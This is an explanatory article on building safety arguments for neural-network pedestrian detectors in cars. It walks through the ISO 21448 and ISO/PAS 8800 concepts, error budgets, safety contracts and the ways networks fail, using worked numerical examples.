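# Building a safety argument for deep neural networks from functional insufficiencies and diverse evidence

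## Functional insufficiencies and what a safety case must show

A deep neural network is a computer model built from many layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the labels that people have attached to a large set of data. Carmakers use such networks mainly for perception, which means working out from sensor data what is on the road. A network can contribute to an accident even though every chip works and every line of code does what its programmer meant, because what it learned is not good enough for the situation. The car industry calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency. Before release, a manufacturer that follows the industry's standards has to argue, with evidence, that the risk from these shortcomings is not unreasonable. This written argument is called a safety case.

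For example, a car might have one forward-facing camera and an automatic emergency brake. The network draws a box around each pedestrian it detects in an image and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The brake engages if a box with a high enough score lies in the car's path and a collision is close. A human does the rest of the driving.

The network can go wrong in two ways. It may output no box for a person who is there, so the brake stays off and the car hits the person unless the driver reacts in time. Or it may produce what engineers call a ghost detection, a box where nobody stands, perhaps on a poster at a bus stop. The car then brakes hard on a clear road, and the vehicle behind may run into it. Raising the score a box needs before the brake engages gives fewer ghost detections but more missed pedestrians, and lowering it does the reverse, so a safety case must cover both errors.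 With an attentive driver, a missed pedestrian leaves in place a danger that existed anyway, whereas a ghost detection creates a danger that would not exist without the brake.

### One missed pedestrian, three documents

Suppose a man in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, and a car hits him without braking. Which standard applies depends on why the car didn't brake.

ISO 26262, the automotive industry's standard for functional safety, covers faults in electronics and software. For example, a memory cell in the camera's processor might fail, or a programmer might swap two coordinates so that the bounding box appears in the next lane. The standard assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

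Perhaps nothing was broken, and the network gave the man a low score because dark coats at dusk were rare in its training data. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually abbreviated SOTIF, covers this case. The causes of hazard it covers include a function's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness when sensor inputs or the environment vary. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly for machine learning. It acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a type of systematic fault, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. Checking the code against its design does not help if the design itself is inadequate.

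ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both older documents to the AI elements of a vehicle. ISO 26262 still covers malfunctions and ISO 21448 still covers insufficiencies, and no third kind of cause is added. (A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is an ISO document that ranks below a full international standard.) Engineers investigating the dark coat would use it for guidance on, for example, what to require of the training data. It does not contain a hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to work on the whole vehicle. It also does not list the properties that make a network safe enough. ISO's stated reason is that applications vary too widely and the technology moves too fast for detailed requirements, so the document sets out principles from which each project builds its own argument. It concentrates on machine learning in general and, as ISO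 notes in its summary, does not go into detail on specific methods such as deep neural networks, so much of that detail has to come from the research literature.

A fourth possibility lies outside the subject. If somebody had stuck a pattern on the van to fool the detector, the accident would fall under the cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, rather than ISO 21448, which excludes attacks.

### The terms of ISO 21448

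ISO defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. For example, if the requirements for the pedestrian detector list people who walk, stand and run but leave out people in wheelchairs, the detector can meet every requirement and still miss a wheelchair user. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as a sensor range that is too short or the low score for the dark coat.

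The line between an insufficient specification and insufficient performance is less sharp for a trained network than the definitions suggest. The training data partly serve as the specification, because they determine in practice what counts as a pedestrian. If the developers never collected pictures of wheelchair users, one engineer may classify the resulting weakness as a gap in the data specification and another as poor performance by the network. The choice of label matters less than recording the weakness and assigning it to someone who can act on it.

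An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, a specific condition of a driving scenario, initiates the system's hazardous reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The inaccurate perception is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the confusion are the triggering condition. For the man at dusk, the triggering condition is the combination of poor light, dark clothing and a van that hides half his body. ISO calls a weakness a "potential" insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and most entries on an engineer's list start out as potential insufficiencies.

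When a triggering condition activates the network's weakness, the immediate result is an output insufficiency, here a missing box. Whether the vehicle then behaves hazardously depends on the rest of the system. If the camera is the only sensor, the missing box directly causes the car not to brake, and ISO classes the weakness as a single-point functional insufficiency. If the car also has a radar that can trigger the brake on its own, harm requires both sensors to fail in the same scene, and the same weakness becomes a multiple-point insufficiency. A safety argument for the network therefore has to describe the system around it.

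An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk for the vehicle. It may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics, or a comparison. For example, ISO suggests that a lane-keeping system's unwanted tug on the steering might be compared with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with. A validation target is a value that engineers use to argue that the criterion is met, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given number of hours. Engineers need targets because they cannot observe, before the vehicle is sold, whether it will meet the criterion on the road, but they can test whether it meets a target. A single criterion may need several targets, and someone can still dispute the claim that meeting them satisfies the criterion.

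### Why unreasonable risk is not the same as error

ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Neither definition includes the number of errors a component makes.

An example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the man is 25 metres ahead, and the camera delivers 20 images a second. If the network misses him in one image and finds him in the next, the car has moved 0.7 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres to stop and has more than 24, so the error adds almost no risk. If the network misses him in 20 consecutive images, the car has covered almost 14 metres and has 11 left, so it hits him at about 14 km/h even if the brakes act at once. An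 error rate averaged over single images is the same whether 20 misses occur in a row or are scattered harmlessly over a day's driving.

A low error rate can also hide an unreasonable risk. For example, a detector might miss only one pedestrian in a thousand, but nearly all of those it misses could be wheelchair users. Demanding a network that never errs is the opposite mistake, because no such pedestrian detector exists and a single counterexample would refute any safety argument that depended on one.

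### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. The areas are shown here with the pedestrian brake.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes | Area 2: tests have shown misses for dark clothing at dusk |
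| Unknown | Area 4: a situation nobody thought of, in which the car brakes correctly anyway | Area 3: a situation nobody thought of, in which the network misses the person |

Developers work mostly on the right-hand column. They shrink Area 2 by improving the system or by restricting its operational design domain, the conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) for which they specify it. They shrink Area 3 by searching for scenarios they hadn't thought of, which then move to Area 2, where they can deal with them. ISO's 2021 draft gave each of the two areas a chapter, and the published standard keeps the division between known and unknown scenarios. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, states the goal as proof that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further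 unsafe ones.

The second part is much harder. Nobody can list the scenarios in Area 3, so the evidence about them has to be indirect, such as the rate at which long test drives still produce surprises. It is harder still for a neural network, because a scenario that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual at the pixel level.

### Safety cases and how to draw them

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Test reports alone are not a safety case. They become evidence when the argument links each one to the claim it supports and to the reason that claim matters for safety.

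Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language for such arguments. Tim Kelly and Rob Weaver described it in a 2004 paper that appears in the bibliography of ISO 21448. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the author divides a claim into smaller ones, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. A fragment for the pedestrian brake might contain four elements, read from the top down:

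- Goal G1: The risk from functional insufficiencies of the pedestrian detector is not unreasonable.
- Strategy S1: Argue separately over each lighting condition in the operational design domain.
- Goal G2: At dusk, the detector misses pedestrians no more often than its performance target allows.
- Solution Sn1: Results of a test on labelled dusk images that the developers did not use in training.

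Arrows run from G1 to S1, from S1 to G2 and from G2 to Sn1. Other elements attach at the side, such as a context box that defines the operational design domain or an assumption that the camera lens is clean. The drawing is useful because it exposes gaps. A reader can quickly see that G2 covers only dusk and that S1 also needs goals for daylight and night. It is harder to judge whether the claim should be divided by lighting at all, since a network may fail for reasons unrelated to light. The notation makes such doubts easy to raise but doesn't help settle them, so a clear diagram is not evidence that the argument is sound.

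The standards contain examples of such structures. ISO's 2021 draft has an annex on structuring the SOTIF argument in GSN, and its August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex with an argument pattern for supervised learning (training on labelled examples). That pattern includes points where the author must justify an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence.

### Why arguments for ordinary software do not carry over

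Safety engineers argue that conventional software is safe by specifying what it must do, following a recognised development process, tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and testing and inspecting the result. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (Schwalbe, 2022) gives three reasons why these forms of evidence weaken or fail for networks: the industry has little experience with them, they produce new types of error, and human auditors can hardly inspect them. The first problem for the pedestrian detector is its specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. If anyone could, a conventional program would be enough. Developers supply labelled examples instead of a definition, but no finite set of examples covers every case.

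Reading the code does not help much either, because the network's behaviour comes from data. The program that runs the network is short and an inspector can check it, but it is the same program whether the network has learned to detect people or has learned nothing. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect children". Schwalbe gives an example of knowledge one would like to verify, that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. A reviewer could look for that rule in conventional code, but in a network someone must first find out whether anything inside it corresponds to "eye".

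Testing also provides weaker evidence for a network than for conventional software. In conventional software, a tester can often argue that one test covers many cases. For example, if the program handles a pedestrian at 20 metres, and the code treats 21 metres in exactly the same way, a second test adds little. Testers can't rely on this argument for a network. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Exhaustive testing is impossible, since the number of different colour images that a two-megapixel camera can produce has more than 14 million digits. Testing a well-chosen sample still supports an estimate of how often the network fails on images drawn in the same way, but it doesn't show that the network will handle a particular image correctly just because it passed on a nearly identical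 one.

### Origins of the approach and state of the standards

The idea of aiming a safety case at a network's functional insufficiencies is older than ISO 21448. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) used an assurance case to work through the problem for perception with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. It also discussed which kinds of evidence could reduce the risk. ISO issued a first version of ISO 21448 in 2019, as a PAS. From 2019 to 2022, the German research project KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") brought carmakers, suppliers and research institutes together to develop a safety argument for pedestrian detection. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications* (Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues,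 including Gauerhof, 2020) divides the requirement on the network into claims according to how networks fail.

As of December 2026, the current editions of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are those published in 2022 and 2024, and ISO is revising both. Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to DIN, the German standards body, and reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's timetable. The draft's stated scope is unchanged from the 2022 edition.

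ISO/PAS 8800 faces a larger change. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and has dropped two proposals for a revised PAS. In their place, it registered two parts of a full international standard on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements, which later parts can refine for particular methods such as machine learning. Two technical reports have been in preparation since June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. For now, teams can consult an example from BSI, the British standards body. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the 2024 text to an object detector but leaves out some of the requirements.

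ISO 26262 is also under revision, and its vocabulary part was a working draft in March 2026. ISO 21448 takes its definitions of risk and unreasonable risk from that vocabulary, so a safety case written now should state which edition of each standard it follows.

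## From a vehicle hazard to a measurable requirement on the network

The top claim in the pedestrian brake's safety case is that the risk from functional insufficiencies is not unreasonable. A test of the network cannot directly confirm or refute that claim, because it measures quantities such as the share of pedestrians the network missed. Engineers connect the claim to such measurements in five steps. They identify a hazard of the vehicle, set an acceptance criterion for it, and decide how much of the permitted risk to allot to perception. They then write a safety contract, which states what the network guarantees and under which assumptions. Finally, they set a performance target, which is a measurable limit on how often the network may violate the guarantee.

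The standards leave most of this work to the manufacturer. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety framework behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their assessment, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's criterion down into performance figures for components but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the breakdown has already been done. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) similarly describes ISO/PAS 8800 as setting out what a project must achieve but leaving open how to quantify and validate it.

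### The semantic gap

All five steps depend on a statement of what the brake is supposed to do. People expect the car to brake for anyone in the road, including a worker crouching over a manhole, a child in a carnival costume and a man who has just fallen off his bicycle. A driver knows this without a list, but an engineer has to write one, and it will hardly ever cover everyone people have in mind.

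Safety researchers call this the semantic gap. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) use a 2015 definition, in which people's intentions for a system are partly unspoken and ambiguous, and "more diverse than the system's explicit and concrete specification". They give three causes: the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system and its interactions with people and other machines, and the transfer of decisions from humans to a system that lacks their understanding of context. For the emergency brake, most of the difficulty comes from the complexity of the street environment, since the driver still makes nearly all the decisions. The transfer of decisions matters much more in a self-driving car.

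A stricter performance target does not close the gap. If the specification leaves out the crouching worker, the test data probably will too, and a network that misses one pedestrian in a million on those data may still miss every crouching worker. Responsibility for the accident is then unclear, because the supplier delivered a network that met the contract. Developers can narrow the gap by checking the specification against accident statistics, traffic law and road recordings, and revising it whenever they find someone it doesn't cover.

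### An error budget for the emergency brake

The brake has two hazards. It may fail to stop the vehicle for a pedestrian, or it may stop the vehicle hard when no pedestrian is there. The calculation below addresses the first hazard, and all its figures are illustrative.

Suppose the acceptance criterion allows at most 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour of driving, or one in ten million hours, from the brake failing to respond. Suppose also that the car meets 10⁻² braking encounters per hour, one in a hundred hours. An encounter here means that a pedestrian is in the car's path, the driver has not reacted, and only the automatic brake can prevent the collision. Dividing one figure by the other gives the permitted failures per encounter:

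10⁻⁷ collisions per hour ÷ 10⁻² encounters per hour = 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter

The system is allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. This limit depends on the encounter rate as well as the criterion. In a city centre where encounters are ten times as frequent, the same criterion allows only one failure in a million encounters.

The next step is to divide the 10⁻⁵ among the parts of the system that can cause a failure. Besides perception, these include the brakes and the software that decides whether a detected person is in the car's path. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assigns all of it to perception, but a real budget would reserve some for the other parts.

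Now add a radar that can trigger the brake on its own. Perception fails only if both sensors miss the pedestrian:

P(both miss) = P(camera network misses) × P(radar misses, given that the network has missed)

If the radar misses 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the network misses, the network is allowed to miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. If the radar misses 1 in 10 of them, the network is allowed to miss only 1 in 10,000. The requirement on the network becomes ten times stricter because the radar's miss rate is higher.

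That property is the radar's miss rate on the people the network fails to detect, not its overall miss rate, which the supplier can probably provide. Those people may be hard for both sensors to detect. The van that hides half of the man at dusk from the camera also reflects radar strongly, and its reflection can drown out his. Measuring this miss rate takes a lot of data. If the network misses one pedestrian in a thousand, 100,000 recorded encounters contain about 100 misses, and a radar that performs as hoped would fail in just one of those.

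Ghost detections need a separate limit, counted per hour because a ghost can appear at any time. Suppose the limit is one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours. At 20 images a second, the network processes 720 million images in that time. If a single ghost box could trigger the brake, the network could produce at most one in all of those images. The braking software can wait for boxes in several consecutive images, but at 50 km/h each extra image adds 0.7 metres to the stopping distance. It can also require the radar to detect the same object, but then a miss by either sensor prevents a necessary stop, and the radar no longer compensates for pedestrians the network misses.

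A vote among three sensors is a common compromise. In a deliberately simplified example from Werling and colleagues, the car brakes if at least two of its camera, lidar (a laser scanner) and radar detect the pedestrian. An error in one sensor then can't prevent a necessary stop or cause a needless one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. From these counts the engineers estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, since a sensor without a recorded miss may still fail. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To reach the same estimate by testing only the finished vehicle, the engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure, a hundred times as much data.

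The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this in their first analysis because the three sensors work on different physical principles. Their full framework also analyzes dependent performance separately, and the example shows why this is needed. If the sensor with one miss also failed on a tenth of the pedestrians missed by the worst sensor, those two would fail together in about 3 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, 27 times the estimate. A test with only three misses in total could not reveal this dependence.

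### The pedestrian-detection contract

A budget figure such as 10⁻³ has no meaning until a safety contract defines what counts as a pedestrian and what counts as a miss. An article in Nautilus explains such contracts using the example of an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. The instrument can be wrong as long as its error has a known bound and the rest of the system allows for it.

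Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed contracts of this kind for learned components in 2017. In 2022, Burton and another group of co-authors published an example for a pedestrian detector that draws bounding boxes. They do not present the example as complete.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Input domain | All situations in an urban environment in which pedestrians could be within range of the vehicle's sensors |
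| Assumptions | Safety-relevant pedestrians measure between 50 and 250 cm and are between 3 and 50 m away |
| Guarantees | In every image, the box is accurate to within 20 cm; the network detects the pedestrian whenever other objects hide less than 50% of them; the score for a successful classification is at least 70% |

The contract also assumes that the developers know or can determine the quality of the camera signal, and that another component checks the network's results over time and compares them with radar and lidar. A car with only a camera could not adopt the same contract without giving up the comparison with radar and lidar.

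Each limit excludes some people from the network's guarantee. The van hides half of the man in the dark coat, so he falls just outside the guarantee, and missing him would not violate it. Another part of the system then has to protect him, perhaps the radar or a rule that slows the car beside parked vans. If "size" means height above the road, the contract also excludes a person lying on the ground. A reviewer can go through the limits and ask which other measure protects each person they exclude.

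The limits also depend on how the car drives. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second can stop within 50 metres from about 88 km/h. That is more than enough in a city, but a manufacturer would have to extend the range to sell the function for country roads.

The 20 cm guarantee is hard to check in a camera image because the number of pixels that 20 cm covers depends on distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it covers about 67 pixels at 3 metres and 4 pixels at 50 metres. A test that allows every box the same error in pixels is therefore too strict up close or too lenient far away.

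Burton et al. give the contract an example target of a remaining accuracy rate of at least 95%, with the residual errors distributed equally across all scenarios. The remaining accuracy rate is the proportion of inputs for which the network gives a correct detection with a score above a threshold, for instance 70%. They intend the target to make it sufficiently unlikely that the network and the component behind it both miss the same pedestrian, so a manufacturer has to know the limits of both to choose the percentage.

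The requirement that errors be equally distributed is meant to keep them from all falling on one group, such as wheelchair users. It makes more sense as an upper limit on the error rate in each scenario, because a developer who cut the error rate in daylight from 5% to 1% and left the others unchanged would make the network safer but violate the requirement as literally written. But engineers can check the limit only for scenarios they have thought of, which excludes the unknown ones in Area 3 of ISO 21448.

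### Errors per image and errors per encounter

An error rate of 5% can't be compared directly with a limit of one missed pedestrian in a thousand, even though it is fifty times higher. The guarantees in the contract apply to single images, whereas the error budget applies to encounters, each of which may last for dozens of images.

In the earlier example of a man 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car can no longer stop in time once the network has missed him in about 19 consecutive images. If the network failed in 5% of images and the failures were independent, the probability of 19 failures in a row would be less than 1 in 10²⁴. But if all the failures came from the 5% of pedestrians who wear dark coats, and the network missed them in every image, it would fail in 5% of encounters, which is fifty times the limit.

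Real networks lie between these two cases, probably closer to the dark coats than to the die, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. The performance target should therefore be set per encounter. Testers need recorded sequences for this, and they should count an encounter as a failure when the network loses the pedestrian for so long that the vehicle cannot stop in time.

### Weighting errors by perception condition

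In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) aim to connect the two levels formally. They illustrate the problem with two sample claims from an earlier safety case template: an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

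Their own template starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among hazardous situations, such as approaching a stopped car. For each situation, the limit is a product of three factors: how often the situation occurs, how often the detector then produces a dangerous sequence of errors, and how often such a sequence ends in a crash. Only the detector's error rate depends directly on the network. Salay and colleagues split it further by what they call perception-only conditions, such as rain, darkness or unusual colours, which make errors more likely without changing how the car has to drive:

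error rate = sum over all conditions of P(condition) × P(error, given the condition)

The conditions must not overlap and must together cover every case, so the template includes a condition for all cases that are not special. The frequencies of the conditions can come from sources unrelated to the network, such as weather offices for rain and sales statistics for vehicle colours.

The following illustrative calculation uses the pedestrian detector's limit of 10⁻³ misses per encounter. It leaves out dry nights for simplicity, but a real calculation would have to include them.

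| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate in this condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 0.00036 |
| Rain | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.00008 |
| Rainy night | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00060 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00104 |

The network falls slightly short of the target. Rainy nights account for 2% of encounters but 58% of the misses, so the network would have passed comfortably on a test set with few rainy nights.

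The developers could collect recordings from rainy nights and retrain the network. They could also restrict the operational design domain by switching the function off on rainy nights. This would lower the rate for the remaining encounters to about 0.00045 but leave people without the brake when they may need it most. A third way to meet the limit should worry a reviewer. If the developers improve the daylight rate from 0.0004 to 0.0003, the total falls to 0.00095, and the network passes while still missing 3 in 100 pedestrians on rainy nights. A weighted total lets good performance in common conditions offset bad performance in rare ones, so the contract also needs a limit for each condition.

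The total also depends on where people drive. If rainy nights made up 5% of encounters and daylight 87%, the same network would miss 0.0019 of pedestrians, almost twice the limit. The radar's ability to catch the network's misses may also vary between conditions. If it does, the calculation should consider both sensors together in each condition.

### The case study of a stopped car

Salay and colleagues tried their template on a lidar detector called PointPillars, using data from daytime summer driving in and around Karlsruhe, for the situation where a stopped car is ahead. From physics and simulation, they found that an interruption of braking at the worst moment becomes dangerous after 0.48 seconds, which rounds up to 5 frames at 10 frames a second. The car's tracking software keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row, so they concluded that a dangerous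 interruption takes at least 14 missed frames.

The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of frames from crowded scenes. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. With these higher rates, and if misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in an approach of 55 frames is 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones. Weighted by how often each type of scene occurs, these probabilities add up to about 10⁻⁴ per approach, with almost nine tenths of the total coming from crowded scenes.

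The figure for crowded scenes is worse because it rests on only 67 frames, against 1,479 for ordinary scenes. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowds. With so few frames, the margin on that rate is wide, and the requirement of 14 misses magnifies it. At the measured rate of 4.5%, the same formula gives roughly 10⁻⁷, about 20,000 times lower than the figure in the safety case. It therefore makes sense to record more crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector.

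The study's final figure is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per time step of a tenth of a second, for this one situation. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the limit corresponds to about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. As it stands, this bound would not support releasing a vehicle, but the true rate could be far lower because the study chose cautious values throughout. For example, it assumed a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every sequence of 14 misses.

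The assumption that misses are independent has the opposite effect. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for atypical ones, because a detector that misses an atypical car once is likely to keep missing it. They suggest a separate formula for each group. Pedestrians differ in shape and clothing, and vary far more than cars do, so the formula for atypical cases may well determine the result for them.

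Despite these weaknesses, the structure is practical when developers retrain the network. They have to measure the error rates at the bottom again, but they can keep the same hazards, conditions and test sets.

### Numerical targets and integrity levels

ISO 26262 derives requirements from hazards differently. Engineers rate a hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and by how well people can control it. Together, the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest, or the label QM (quality management) if ordinary care is enough. The level determines which development and test methods the standard calls for. For software, the standard calls for properties such as freedom from certain run-time errors, and for methods that can check them, rather than a permitted failure rate for each level.

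This works for conventional code because a programmer who finds an error can correct it. Werling and colleagues consider the main limitation of ISO 26262 for automated driving to be its expectation that engineers will resolve every error they find. Their example is a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. Intensive testing will always reveal violations. Engineers can improve the system, but they can never be certain that it will meet the requirement under a new combination of conditions. They also cannot use an integrity level to decide when the remaining violations are few enough.

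Werling and colleagues consider the problem much smaller when a driver supervises the car. In their example of a lane-keeping system, a violent pull on the steering wheel would be uncontrollable and require a safety mechanism at ASIL D, but a simple limit on the steering force can serve as that mechanism without perception. The driver can correct the weaker errors that remain, so an acceptable rate might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a manufacturer can demonstrate on the road.

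The pedestrian brake fits this pattern only in part. It has a supervising driver, but limiting the braking force would weaken necessary stops as well as needless ones. And if the criterion is 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, it permits an average of one collision in ten million hours of driving. A single car would need more than 1,100 years to drive that long, so the manufacturer has to break the criterion down after all.

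A safety case for the network needs integrity levels for the code that executes the network and the hardware it runs on, and a numerical target for the behaviour the network has learned. Burton and Herd likewise conclude that a robust argument combines qualitative arguments with quantitative evidence. They describe safety assurance as an effort to make decisions with known probabilities and avoid those with unknown probabilities. An error budget appears to rest on known probabilities even if half of its figures are guesses, so each figure should come with a source and a range.

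### End-to-end driving networks

The derivation so far assumes that the network outputs boxes. An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data into a planned path or steering and braking commands, and it need not produce an intermediate list of pedestrians. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that manufacturers can hardly justify such systems by standards alone, because validated standards and guidance for them are lacking. The problem also matters for driver assistance, where AI is spreading rapidly in both perception and decision-making, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

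The first steps of the derivation still apply when there is no separate perception component. The hazard and the acceptance criterion describe the vehicle, so they do not depend on how its software is organised. The limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter also stands, but engineers cannot assign perception its share because there is no separate component to receive it. They can still assume a pedestrian of 50 to 250 cm at a distance of 3 to 50 metres, but they cannot demand a box within 20 cm if there is no box. They have to write the guarantee in terms of behaviour, for example that the car begins to brake early enough to stop.

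Such a guarantee is closer to what people care about, and it removes the awkward conversion from images to encounters. Weighting by condition still works, with failures to brake in place of missed detections. However, the guarantee requires more evidence. If one network combines camera, lidar and radar internally, engineers have no separate miss rates to multiply, so they lose the hundredfold reduction in evidence from the three-sensor example. They have to demonstrate the 10⁻⁵ for the network as a whole, mostly in simulation, because the network's commands change what the sensors record next and fixed recordings do not capture this effect.

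Some end-to-end networks output detected objects as a by-product. Applying the old contract to those detections would make a weak argument unless the developers can also show that the driving commands depend on them. Without that dependence, the network might detect the man at dusk correctly and still drive on.

A more promising option is to add a separate safeguard alongside the driving network. *UniSTPA* (2025), a safety analysis framework for end-to-end driving, includes a safety monitor and a safety response in its control loop. The pedestrian brake could fill this role, with its own detector, its own contract and the authority to stop the car. The error budget then has two factors again. If the driving network fails to brake in 10⁻³ of encounters and the separate brake misses 1 in 100 of those pedestrians, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁵, as before. As with the radar, the 1 in 100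 has to hold for the pedestrians the driving network misses. It probably does not if both networks were trained on the same recordings and those contain few people in dark coats at dusk.

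## Breaking the requirement down by the ways a network can fail

In the example budget, the network may miss one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters. The obvious way to support that claim is to test the network on many encounters and count the misses. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes down what such a test would have to establish. In simplified form, the network is acceptable if

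P(guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold) ≥ required level

The required level here would be 0.999. The probability covers every input that can occur in the operational design domain, weighted by how often it occurs. A test only gives a stand-in for it:

measured failure rate = inputs that meet the assumptions but violate a guarantee ÷ inputs that meet the assumptions

The failure rate measured in testing is a good stand-in for the rate on the road if the test inputs occur in the same proportions as they do there. Nobody fully knows those proportions for city traffic, and a network's errors cluster around particular kinds of input. Burton concludes that a measured failure rate will typically not be enough. The safety case also needs reasons to believe that the network's weaknesses stay within bounds.

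The 2020 paper by Schwalbe, Knie, Sämann and colleagues builds its safety argument around the ways a network can fail. It considers the same kind of pedestrian braking system and focuses on wrong detections rather than early or late ones. It starts from a bias in how people test. An assessor who sees the network detect a woman in a red coat expects it to detect her in a blue one. The network may not behave as expected, so the safety case has to state such expectations as claims and support them.

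### Opacity and three causes of error

Schwalbe and colleagues distinguish opacity, which weakens the safety argument, from three weaknesses that can harm a pedestrian. Opacity, or the black-box property, means that people can hardly tell what the network has learned. It causes no accidents on its own, because a network that found every pedestrian would be just as safe on the road if nobody understood how it did so. But when the network misses the man in the dark coat, engineers cannot simply look up whether the coat, the dusk or the van was responsible, so they don't know whom else it would miss or which images to test next.

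The other three weaknesses are failures of generalisation, meaning that the network does worse on new images than on its training images. The simplest affects images close in meaning to the training data but different in a few attributes, such as weather. If few training images show rain, the network may miss many pedestrians in rain. It may also have memorised its training images, or learned too little from them.

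In the second kind of failure, the network's internal logic is wrong. The network learns whatever correlations the training data contain, so if most of the pedestrians stood at crossings, it may learn to predict a pedestrian below every traffic light. These errors follow a rule that a person can put into words. The vehicle might brake at an empty crossing and fail to brake for somebody in the middle of the block.

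The last kind is instability under small changes to the image. Besides deliberate attacks, Schwalbe and colleagues list fog, dust on the sensor, faulty pixels, transmission errors and changes to the sensor's installation.

### The performance, reasoning and stability claims

The safety case must support one claim for each failure of generalisation. Opacity has no claim of its own, but it makes all three claims harder to support.

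| Claim | Sub-claims | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: the network performs safely on a semantic approximation of the input domain | Sufficient weighted performance overall; sufficient performance on every safety-critical slice | The network misses many pedestrians in rain |
| Reasoning: the network applies the logic that people assumed when they defined the approximation | It represents the relevant concepts internally; it reasons correctly with them | The network predicts pedestrians below traffic lights |
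| Stability: the output does not change under relevant slight perturbations | Stability under each relevant type of perturbation | An imperceptible change to the image removes a box |

It is safer to cite the claims by name than by number, because the paper uses G3.1 and G3.2 for the parts of the reasoning claim and again for stability. A safety case that cites "G3.1" would therefore be ambiguous.

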